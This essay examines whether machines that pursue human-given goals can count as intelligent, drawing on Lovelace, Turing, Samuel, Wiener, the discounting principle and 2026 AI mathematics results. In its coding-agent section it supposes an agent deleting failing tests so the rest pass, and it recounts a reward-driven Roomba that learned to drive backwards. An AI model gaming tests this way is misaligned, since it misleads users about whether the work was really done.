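# Why people discount machine intelligence that serves human-given goals, and whether machines that set their own goals would change that judgement

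## What it means for a machine's goal to be given by people

Some people accept that a machine can do something difficult but deny that it is intelligent, because a person chose what it should do. Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in his 2020 book *Birth of Intelligence* that present AI falls short of true intelligence because it is "designed to solve the problems chosen by humans" (quoted in The Next Web, *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent*, 2021). His reasons are part of a wider theory that ties intelligence to life and self-replication, which he explained in a *Q&A* with Johns Hopkins Medicine (2020), but one can hold the judgement without accepting the theory.

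People who discount machine intelligence because it serves human-given goals start from a factual claim, that people set the goals of present machines. They infer that a system working toward someone else's goal does not count as intelligent, however well it works. The inference raises most of the philosophical problems, but the factual claim is also less simple than it sounds. People can set a machine's goal by typing a sentence or by writing a scoring formula years earlier, and these methods leave very different amounts for the machine to work out.

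A system's *objective* is the quantity or outcome that its design, training or instructions direct it toward. A *human-given goal* is a goal whose content came from a designer, trainer or user rather than from the system itself.

### Where human choices enter

A chess engine is a clear example of a machine whose goal is given by people. Its programmers write in the rule that checkmate wins. The engine then tries each promising move, then the replies to it, and so on to some depth, assuming that the opponent will always pick the move that is worst for the engine. It can rarely follow a game to the end, so it also needs a way to score unfinished positions. In older engines, programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand (a pawn worth 1, a rook 5, a queen 9, with corrections for things like the safety of the king). In many newer ones, a neural network estimates the score. In both kinds, people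 decided that the program should play chess and what counts as winning. They did not choose its moves, and they could not have found most of the moves a strong engine plays.

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Learning adjusts the program to increase the total reward it can expect, usually written r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Designers choose γ and, more importantly, the rule that turns events into rewards.

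Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba ended up always driving backwards. The objective was entirely the programmer's, since he had chosen every part of the reward, but he didn't want the Roomba to drive backwards. A person can set a machine's objective without choosing or foreseeing how the machine will pursue it.

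The third system is a language-model agent, a network that produces text and is connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that let its output trigger actions. Human choices enter it in at least four places.

The earliest goal that people give a language model is the training loss. The developer gathers a very large body of text and adjusts the network to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The loss is near zero when p is close to 1 and grows large as p approaches 0. This formula measures only prediction and has no term for helping anyone or writing code. However, the people who wrote the text had purposes of every kind, and the network learns to continue writing that those purposes shaped.

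Later, the developer trains the model with rewards. The model produces answers, and the developer scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people comparing answers, from another network trained to predict those comparisons, or, for code and mathematics, from a program that checks the result. This is reinforcement learning again, and it has the same problem as the Roomba, because the score only stands in for what the developer wants.

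The other two layers consist of words. The product's developer writes standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation begins, such as what the product is for and which actions need permission. Then a user types a request.

"Given" means different things at these layers. The loss and the reward change the network's weights, the numbers that fix how it responds, and normally stop doing so when training ends. Instructions and requests are text that the model interprets, and they don't change the weights. Only through instructions and requests do people give the model a goal in the everyday sense, as a manager gives an employee a task. Training is closer to breeding dogs, because it makes some tendencies likely and the trainers then have to check whether those tendencies match what they intended. A critic therefore has good grounds for saying that people chose the goal in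 a request. People clearly chose the training procedure too, but it is much less clear that they chose the tendencies it produced.

### A coding agent and its subgoals

Suppose nine of a project's sixty automated tests fail, and a programmer tells a coding agent to make the tests pass. The agent runs the tests and sees that seven of the error messages mention dates, so it looks for the code that reads dates. That code won't run on its own because a library is missing, so the agent installs the library. It writes a short script that reproduces one of the failures, finds that the code drops the time zone, fixes this and reruns all the tests. The seven tests now pass, but a test that used to pass fails because another part of the program relied on the bug. The agent fixes that part too and turns to the last two failures. By the end it has pursued dozens of goals that nobody listed, and the programmer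 may never hear of most of them.

Nearly all of these are *subgoals*, goals a system adopts only because they help it reach another. A *final goal* is one the system pursues for its own sake. One way to tell them apart is that a subgoal loses its purpose if the higher goal goes away. If the programmer cancels her request, for example, the agent has no remaining reason to install the library.

It is harder to say whether "make the tests pass" is the agent's final goal. It is the last goal in the chain that anyone wrote down, but perhaps the agent pursues it only as a way of doing what users ask, or of doing whatever its training rewarded. An ordinary session would look the same in all three cases. For the programmer, passing tests are clearly a subgoal, because she wants software that works. Suppose the agent deletes the nine failing tests. The remaining tests all pass, which fits the wording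 of her request, but she has gained nothing. The agent has taken an unwelcome route to the goal it was given, much as the Roomba did, rather than rebelling against that goal.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a system's mission and its goals, which are "how" it carries out the mission. Different sets of goals can serve one mission, and the goals can change while the mission stays the same. The paper considers an agent more autonomous if it can pursue a richer set of goals. By that measure, the coding agent could score well even though its mission came entirely from somebody else.

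Autonomy has at least two meanings. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) gives a philosophical definition, the ability to decide the goal of one's action, and one from NASA, the ability to function independently to achieve goals. The coding agent has a good deal of *operational autonomy*, which means acting without step-by-step guidance toward a goal that may have come from someone else. *Goal autonomy* means choosing or revising one's own goals, including final goals. The agent would show some of that if it dropped the tests and began rewriting the project's documentation because it judged this more worthwhile, and not because the documentation would help it carry out any instruction.

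Some cases fall in between. If the agent stopped to report that two of the tests check for the wrong behaviour, it might be revising its goal, or it might just be interpreting the request as the programmer meant it.

Recent scales of AI autonomy mostly measure operational autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's remaining role and illustrates them all with the same user request, so the goal stays fixed as supervision decreases. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) distinguishes agents by their ability to plan and carry out sequences of actions toward specific goals without detailed guidance. In a scale reviewed in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a system at the top level performs all tasks without oversight or control, but the scale does not specify who chose the tasks. A three-level scheme from 1990, which *AI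 Must not be Fully Autonomous* prefers, does include an agent that develops its own objectives. Readers told that an agent is "highly autonomous" therefore usually learn little about whose goal it is pursuing.

A machine can decide a great deal while pursuing a goal that a person gave it, as in a session that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. He left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, helper processes that each took on part of the work. The subagents ran 2,400 shell commands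 in total.

The hypothesis remained unproved, but Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Nobody had asked for that result, and Claude also offered, unprompted, to write it up as a paper. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, although the company also published transcripts and a machine-checkable proof. Even if the account is accurate, it is strong evidence of operational autonomy but weak evidence of goal autonomy. The new bound came out of work on the assigned problem, writing up a result is a natural way to finish such work, and Sumner restarted the work after the first failure.

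### Intelligence, agency and consciousness

When people say that a machine is not really intelligent, they may be denying that it is intelligent, that it is an agent, or that it is conscious, and they often deny all three at once. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), for example, holds that AI systems have no agency in any meaningful sense. On its account, agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, the possibility of a different outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility, whereas AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. This account combines an objection about where goals come from with an objection about consciousness, though a machine could in principle meet one condition and fail the other.

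*Agency* is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, and accounts differ on whether the goals must be the agent's own. If they need not be, the coding agent easily qualifies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set an even lower bar for talk of mental states. His "intentional stance", which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises, is the practice of attributing beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour one can predict well by doing so, including a thermostat. If the goals must be the agent's own, whether the coding agent qualifies depends on what "own" means.

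Consciousness is a separate matter. In Thomas Nagel's 1974 phrase, a system is conscious if there is "something it is like" to be that system. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence does not require this, and gives the example of a small program that solves calculus problems. The paper measures intelligence by how closely a system's outputs match genuine instances of a concept, in this case correctly solved problems. The program's solutions would be indistinguishable from valid ones, so it would score very high within its narrow field, yet few people would call it conscious. The example works only for someone who accepts the paper's definition, and Lee would presumably answer that the program is not intelligent either.

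Agency and consciousness may also be separable. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines free will as having intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control over one's actions. An outside observer could in principle establish all three, so a system might have free will without experiencing anything. It might also have experiences without controlling anything. The paper accepts that agency and consciousness would be necessarily linked if someone showed that intentional agency requires consciousness.

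Whether people chose a machine's goal matters most to whether the machine is an agent, and then only on demanding accounts of agency. It matters to whether the machine is intelligent if intelligence is defined as requiring goals of one's own. It matters very little to whether the machine is conscious, since carrying out orders doesn't stop a soldier from feeling the cold.

### The Riemann proof of November 2026

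People could once dispute machine intelligence just by naming important things that machines could not do, though the list kept changing as machines improved (the *AI effect*). That is now much harder in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted it. No human has read the whole argument, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the machine check as the closest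 thing to confirmation available for now.

The goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis certainly came from a person. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge had said after graduating from Harvard that solving it was his dream. He also supplied part of the method. In his own account, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogue of it, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof is therefore poor evidence about what Claude can do alone, though it is good evidence that Claude can contribute at the very top of research mathematics.

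Some critics still argue from capability. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to talk of superintelligence by pointing to driving and to robots that cannot match an eight-year-old, as NDTV reported in *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Others now focus on who poses the questions. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström recounts that within a week of the news, a fellow researcher told him that no AI had independently posed a question on a par with Riemann's because AI lacks genuine creativity. Häggström replies that a problem takes years to acquire such prestige, and AI has done independent research-level mathematics for less than one year. This is a single conversation retold by an opponent, but a mathematician writing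 in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) makes a similar, milder claim that current models would not have known to ask the right questions behind compressed sensing, the mathematics that made MRI scans faster.

To say that a machine "could not have asked the question" is still to make a claim about capability, which a machine that asked good questions would refute. Solving harder problems would not answer the objection that "the question was not its own", because that objection is about where the goal came from. Lee has used both kinds of argument. In a talk that The Johns Hopkins News-Letter covered in *Defining intelligence: a talk with Daeyeol Lee* (2023), he argued that language models are not intelligent because AI cannot play the coordination game, in which players gain by matching one another's choices, and so has no need to understand language. A model that played the game well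 would undercut that argument but would not answer his complaint about problems chosen by humans.

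## The argument that credit belongs to whoever set the problem

People often argue that any intelligence in a machine's solution belongs to the person who supplied the problem. They often quote Ada Lovelace, who wrote about a century before the electronic computer, or Arthur Samuel. But Lovelace and Samuel also relied on the claim that people supply the method, which was true of the machine Lovelace wrote about but is false of many machines today.

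### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 Lovelace, an English mathematician, published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She added her own notes, and in the last of them, Note G, she warned readers not to exaggerate the machine's powers. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

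The important words are "know how". Note G also explains how the engine could compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in many mathematical formulas. Lovelace had to work out each multiplication, division and subtraction, and the order in which punched cards would call for them. But she wrote in Note F that the engine could do a calculation nobody had ever done, provided people knew the series of operations, and she suspected that much of its value might lie there. On her account, people choose the problem and the procedure, and the engine produces an answer that may be new to everyone.

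Lovelace's remark describes a machine that needs a person to specify every step, and this stayed roughly true of ordinary programs for a long time. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, Burck (1964) explained to readers of Fortune that people still had to tell a computer, in minute detail, how to do something as well as what to do. If a program works out its own procedure, Lovelace's reason for denying it originality no longer applies, even if a person chose the problem.

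In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the mathematician Alan Turing responded to the objection that any intelligence a machine shows merely reflects that of its creator. He said this was like giving a teacher the credit for a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim the results "unless he had actually communicated them to his pupil".

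Turing's exception matters a lot. A pupil who writes down a proof the teacher dictates has discovered nothing, but a pupil who is taught algebra and then answers a question the teacher suggests has made the discovery. Setting a problem is like the second case, because a question doesn't normally contain its answer. A critic could object that pupils have minds before they meet their teachers, whereas engineers build the whole machine. The difference is real, but it is hard to see why it should give the engineers the credit. Parents have a larger part in making a child than teachers do, and they don't get credit for the theorems the child proves.

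Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing answered Lovelace by name. If she meant that machines never do anything really new, he doubted that people could pass the same test, since a person's original work may have grown out of what they were taught. If she meant that machines cannot surprise us, he reported that they surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated too hastily what they would do. He expected critics to say that such surprises come from a creative act in his own mind and reflect no credit on the machine. He replied that being surprised takes the same mental act whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine.

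I̶t̶ is not a strong answer.

Surprise only shows that the observer failed to predict something, and the Roomba that drove backwards surprised its owner without being clever. Turing made a better point when he warned against assuming that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but people who know the rules still don't know the answer. Even if a machine's output follows strictly from what people put in, those people may have been far from working it out themselves.

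### Wiener, Samuel and the draughts program

Samuel, an engineer at IBM, built a draughts (checkers) program that was an early test of the argument. It scored each position as w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measures a feature of the position, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is that feature's weight. As it played, the program compared a position's score with the score it got by looking several moves ahead, and changed the weights to bring the two closer. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel reported that a program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He had supplied the rules, a rough list of features and what he called a sense of direction, which came from a fixed rule that having more pieces is good, but the program itself found the weights that made it a better player than he was.

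Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought such programs refuted the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he rejected it "in its entirety". He wrote that draughts machines could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and that they showed originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted their strategy. He admitted that their list of features was rigid and that they were clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout the game.

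Wiener was mainly worried about control. A machine may finish its task long before its owners understand what it is doing, so they may object too late. He compared the machine's owner to a slaveholder who wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, in September 1960 and disagreed, even though his own program could beat him. In extracts from the reply in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. He said any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by the programmer's rules. He seems to have objected more to Wiener's alarm than to Wiener's description of the program.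 In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on an earlier Wiener paper. He called it level-headed because Wiener saw no great harm in computers there, and contrasted it with later papers, including the 1960 article.

Samuel had good grounds for what he said about intentions. If his program was trying to do anything, it was trying to win at draughts, and that was because he had set it up to. We would now call his "subsidiary intentions" subgoals.

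Samuel's argument was weaker when he said that nothing comes out of the machine that has not gone in. This is true of the weights only if putting in a learning procedure counts as putting in everything the procedure later finds. By that standard, nothing comes out of a person that genes, upbringing and experience did not put in. Samuel recognized this implication, writing that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. His argument therefore separates people from machines only for readers who already think the human will is not mechanical.

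Decades later, people made the same argument about AlphaGo, a far stronger program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that no human had anticipated. In *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?*, McClelland, a Stanford psychologist who helped develop neural-network models of the mind, attributes AlphaGo's abilities to the brilliance of its designers and engineers. He adds that AlphaGo has no will of its own, because its designers wrote its objective function.

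The designers' brilliance explains how AlphaGo became good at Go, but it doesn't show that AlphaGo lacks skill or that the designers could have found the move themselves. McClelland becomes less certain by the end of his essay. He points out that human goals are not entirely our own either, since soldiers and health workers often serve goals larger than themselves, and writes that AlphaGo's innovative moves leave him wondering how much autonomy innovation needs.

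### What a given goal explains away

People who say "it only did that because someone told it to" are using a kind of reasoning that often works well. Harold Kelley, an American social psychologist, called it the *discounting principle* in the early 1970s. People give a possible cause less weight when another plausible cause could explain the same result. If a stranger smiles at you in the street, you may conclude that she is in a good mood, but you should be less sure about a shop assistant, because smiling is part of her job.

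A calculation with invented numbers shows what this reasoning can support. Suppose that a system will pursue outcome X if it wants to or if someone tells it to. Before watching it, we put the probability that it wants X at 0.2 and, independently, the probability that someone has told it to pursue X at 0.5. The probability that at least one is true is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If we then see the system pursuing X, the probability that it wants X rises to 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33.

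Now we learn that someone did tell the machine to pursue X. It would have done so whether it wanted to or not, so its behaviour is no evidence of what it wants, and the probability that it wants X returns to 0.20. It doesn't fall to zero, because a machine may also want what it was told to pursue, just as a child sent to bed may also be tired.

Skill works differently. Suppose the probability that the system is skilled is 0.5, that a skilled system succeeds at the task with probability 0.9, and that an unskilled one succeeds with probability 0.1. After a success, the probability that it is skilled is

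(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Nothing in this formula depends on who set the task. The probability would change if someone had also supplied the method, because then an unskilled system could succeed too. If following the method gives even an unskilled system a 0.9 chance, success is no evidence of skill and the probability goes back to 0.5. Smaller amounts of help have smaller effects:

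| Help from people | Chance that an unskilled system succeeds | Probability of skill after a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The task only | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| The task and a useful hint | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| The task and much of the method | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| The task and the whole method | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Whoever sets a machine's goal may be the source of its apparent motive, but can take credit for its competence only by also helping with the method. This is why Lovelace's argument worked for the Analytical Engine, and why Turing let a teacher claim a pupil's results only if the teacher had communicated them to the pupil.

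The person who sets a problem can also supply part of the method. Experts often know which questions are ready to be answered, and they may word a question in a way that suggests an approach or break a hard problem into easy ones. Each of these makes an unskilled system more likely to succeed. Levent Alpöge, for example, guided Claude during the Riemann proof, so it is reasonable to give Claude less credit for that proof than if he had only typed in the hypothesis. A critic making this argument about another case has to show that there was guidance in that case too.

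Someone might object that credit is not a probability, since we also give it as a reward or an honour, and whoever had the idea of doing something may deserve a share. That seems right, but the person who had the idea and the person who carried it out get credit for different things. Pope Julius II commissioned the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, and we can admire his ambition without thinking any less of Michelangelo's ability as a painter.

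When the worker is human, observers often discount too little for the fact that the task was assigned. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate what the writers really believed, on a scale from 10 (against Castro) to 70 (for him). When the students believed that the writers had chosen their side, their estimates averaged 59.6 for pro-Castro writers and 17.4 for anti-Castro writers. When they believed that an instructor had assigned the side, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9.

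The gap shrank only from 42 points to 21, although the last two numbers should have been about the same if the assignment fully explained what a writer had written. The students had some reason to infer a writer's views from an assigned essay, because a writer may argue the position with enough enthusiasm to suggest real belief. Even so, they seem to have inferred too much.

The critic of machine intelligence knows that a task was assigned and refuses to infer ability from it, though the assignment leaves that inference open. This is nearly the opposite of the mistake the students made when they inferred motive from work they knew was assigned, which the assignment should largely have prevented. The contrast doesn't prove that people hold machines to a different standard, since Jones and Harris asked about opinions and not about skill. Testing that would require asking the same people to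 judge humans and machines doing the same assigned task.

### Choosing problems as a skill

The argument about credit is strongest in research, because choosing problems is part of a researcher's job. A scientist who could only answer other people's questions, which is all an exam requires of a student, would lack an ability that her colleagues value highly. For McClelland, the hallmark of intelligence is identifying new challenges as well as solving them. He illustrates this with Dana, an imaginary PhD student who begins with a project that she and her supervisor agree on and gradually takes charge of it.

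The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi called this skill *problem finding* and described a study of it in *The Creative Vision* (1976). They asked 31 art students to each choose some of 27 objects on a table, arrange them and draw a still life. They recorded how many objects each student handled, how closely the student examined them, how unusual the choices were, and whether the student kept changing the arrangement or the drawing. Experts tended to rate the drawings as more original when the students had explored more. When the researchers followed the students up years later, those who had explored more had been somewhat more successful as artists.

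This was a small study at a single art school, and the students who explored more may have been more committed to art. It still gives some support to the idea that finding a good problem is a skill partly separate from technique. It also shows that people can find problems within a goal someone else has set, because the researchers had told every student to draw a still life from the objects on the table.

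Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has argued that coming up with a really good conjecture is harder than proving one. Some mathematicians hold a similar view. After OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, the blog Proofs and Prompts collected mathematicians' responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). One of them, Nicholas Williams, wrote that mathematicians don't only solve open problems but also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. But he felt that the era in which the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart was ending. In August, an expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* (2026) had predicted that universities would need to put more weight on formulating problems and less on completing proofs.

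These comments are reasonable, but a machine's success on problems that people chose is weak evidence either way about whether it could choose good ones. If people choose every problem, two systems that are equally good at proofs will have nearly the same record, even if only one of them has any taste in problems. An observer should therefore remain about as uncertain about a machine's taste as before.

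I say "nearly" the same record because a long proof requires many smaller choices.

Whoever writes a proof has to decide which intermediate statements are worth proving, and a system with no taste would probably waste its effort on the wrong ones. Some algorithms also propose their own tasks, so researchers can test this judgement directly.

Mathematicians do not usually take credit away from people who solve someone else's problem. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. People take the proof as evidence of Wiles's intelligence, not Fermat's. A critic could reply that Wiles chose to spend years on the theorem, whereas a machine works on whatever people give it. That choice is a good reason to admire Wiles's determination, but the proof would have been just as difficult if a supervisor had assigned it.

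### Who chose the problems in 2026

AI companies themselves say that people still choose much of what their systems work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI stated that people still set its research priorities.

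In the same month, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used "leads" for a level of work that Claude does under human supervision, and it rated the work with its own models. The increase suggests that Claude is taking over more of the work, but it doesn't show how often Claude chose the research question, as a person leading a project often would.

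In mathematics, the public record makes it easier to see who contributed what. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had posed the problem eight decades earlier and offered a cash prize for settling it. According to the Washington Post, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the solution had emerged without human input. He must have meant input into the solution, since the question came from Erdős and people at OpenAI gave it to the model. If Bubeck's account is accurate, this case belongs in the top row of the table, and the model deserves full credit for competence.

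In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on problems whose main question had gone at least a decade without progress. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, and people then used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

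Willison also described a case in which people may have left more of the choice to the machine. Anthropic used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography, and in one prompt told it to ignore low-hanging fruit and do proper research that would produce hard findings. The prompt set a standard for the findings but left open what they should be. Someone who asks for "something hard" has chosen less of the problem than someone who asks for a proof of a particular theorem.

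The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the published results into 372 groups. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI also decided which results were significant enough to publish and did not release the prompts. Mathematicians had posed the questions over many decades and OpenAI picked which ones to try, so as far as the public record shows, the model chose none of the problems.

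Some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had made these choices. Henry Wilton wrote in Proofs and Prompts that open problems are a resource that the mathematical community built up over decades or centuries, and that the community gave them their value. He complained that OpenAI had not explained how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. Dividing 372 by 4,000 (about 9%) doesn't give a success rate, because a group may contain answers to several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct results that it found uninteresting. Some of the published results are also wrong or incomplete. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) notes that several papers have already needed retraction or amendment.

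Knowing how OpenAI selected the problems would help people estimate how reliable the model is. The results would be less impressive if, for example, the company had looked for neglected questions that were easier than they seemed. That doesn't seem to have happened in at least one field. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, wrote in Proofs and Prompts that the list contained almost all the major open problems in his field, including one he had tried many times with ChatGPT. Even if the failure rate was high, the successes would still be evidence of mathematical ability, because a system without it would not stumble on a correct proof of a famous conjecture just because it had 4,000 chances.

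A more serious question is whether the proofs are correct. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that OpenAI had put only about 300 of the results into a form that a computer can check. It also reports that researchers had found that some papers contained nonsensical explanations and that other people had already proved some of the results.

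The choice of problems also reveals something about motive. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. Competition between the two companies fully explains why the model worked on those problems, so we need not suppose that it was curious about them. The calculation supports this kind of discounting.

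TechSpot reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians asked AI developers to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI refused, saying that it needed to keep evaluating its models to develop better tools for science. Both sides assumed that people would decide what the models worked on, but they disagreed about which people.

### Disputes about who supplied the method

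The most bitter arguments over credit in 2026 were about where the ideas in a solution came from. In September OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had also been working on it. According to Information Age, they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and spent about $15 million on computing to find a solution. Hindustan Times describes a milder allegation, that the model may have drawn on one academic's unpublished work. OpenAI denies it.

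If the allegation is true, the model had help with the method, and observers should lower their estimate of its ability according to how much of the solution was in those ideas. If it is false, the achievement stands. Everyone agrees that the model did not pose the Navier–Stokes problem, and neither side's case depends on who did. By October the suspicion had spread. Tom's Hardware reports Buckmaster as saying that some researchers feared they had unintentionally contributed to OpenAI's results by using its tools.

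Using published ideas is different, because every mathematician does it. In Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer described a favourite trick of his that replaces a manifold (a space that looks flat when one zooms in far enough) with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had taken it further. Sauer was stunned to find the trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common, and he called those solutions deeply creative. He deserves credit for showing how useful the trick is. But his papers did not explain how to solve those two problems, and the model seems to have worked out for itself that the trick would help. A human who did that would cite Sauer and get credit for the solutions.

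The same distinction applies outside mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen responded that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). How much credit Claude deserves depends on what those findings contained. Claude may have added little if they already pointed to the discovery, but its contribution was substantial if they were data in which nobody had noticed the important pattern. In either case, the group's decision to spend four years on that system was valuable, and would have been even if Claude had done all of the later reasoning.

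## How machine successes stop counting as intelligence

People can deny that a machine is intelligent, without crediting anyone else, by deciding that the task never needed intelligence. They often decide this soon after a machine has done the task. The *AI effect* is this habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence, or as distinctively human, once machines have it. If the complaint about human-given goals is another case of the habit, it deserves less weight than if critics held it all along.

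Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking. She also described an "odd paradox" in which programs that worked soon became part of whatever business used them, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they had not yet solved.

Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002) describes the same thing happening to handwriting recognition. Once it became a useful product, people decided it had never been AI. The article quotes Rodney Brooks, then head of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT): "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical." In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Lord of the Robots* (2002), Brooks said people didn't notice that AI was already everywhere, for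 example in cars' fuel injection and airport gate scheduling.

The best-known version of the idea is the slogan "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". In his online *CV*, the computer scientist Larry Tesler complained that this misquoted him, and that he had said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". His version is about intelligence itself rather than what to call a field of research. He thought many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

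Calling a program "the gate scheduler" instead of "AI" needn't express any opinion about its intelligence. Prospect notes that researchers had been dropping the term AI since the late 1980s in favour of narrower names such as neural networks. Chess is better evidence, because people said beforehand what a machine's success would mean.

### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1948 Turing used chess for an early version of his imitation game. A judge played against another person and against a "paper machine", a person following written rules as a computer would. Turing had tried something similar himself and reported that the judge might find it quite difficult to tell the opponents apart.

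Two years later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a plan for a chess program. He noted that people generally believed skilful chess required thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to either accept that thinking could be mechanical or "further restrict our concept" of thinking. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, were more hopeful. They suggested that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

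Early chess programs played badly, and in 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this as evidence against AI. Two years later, a program called Mac Hack beat him at chess.

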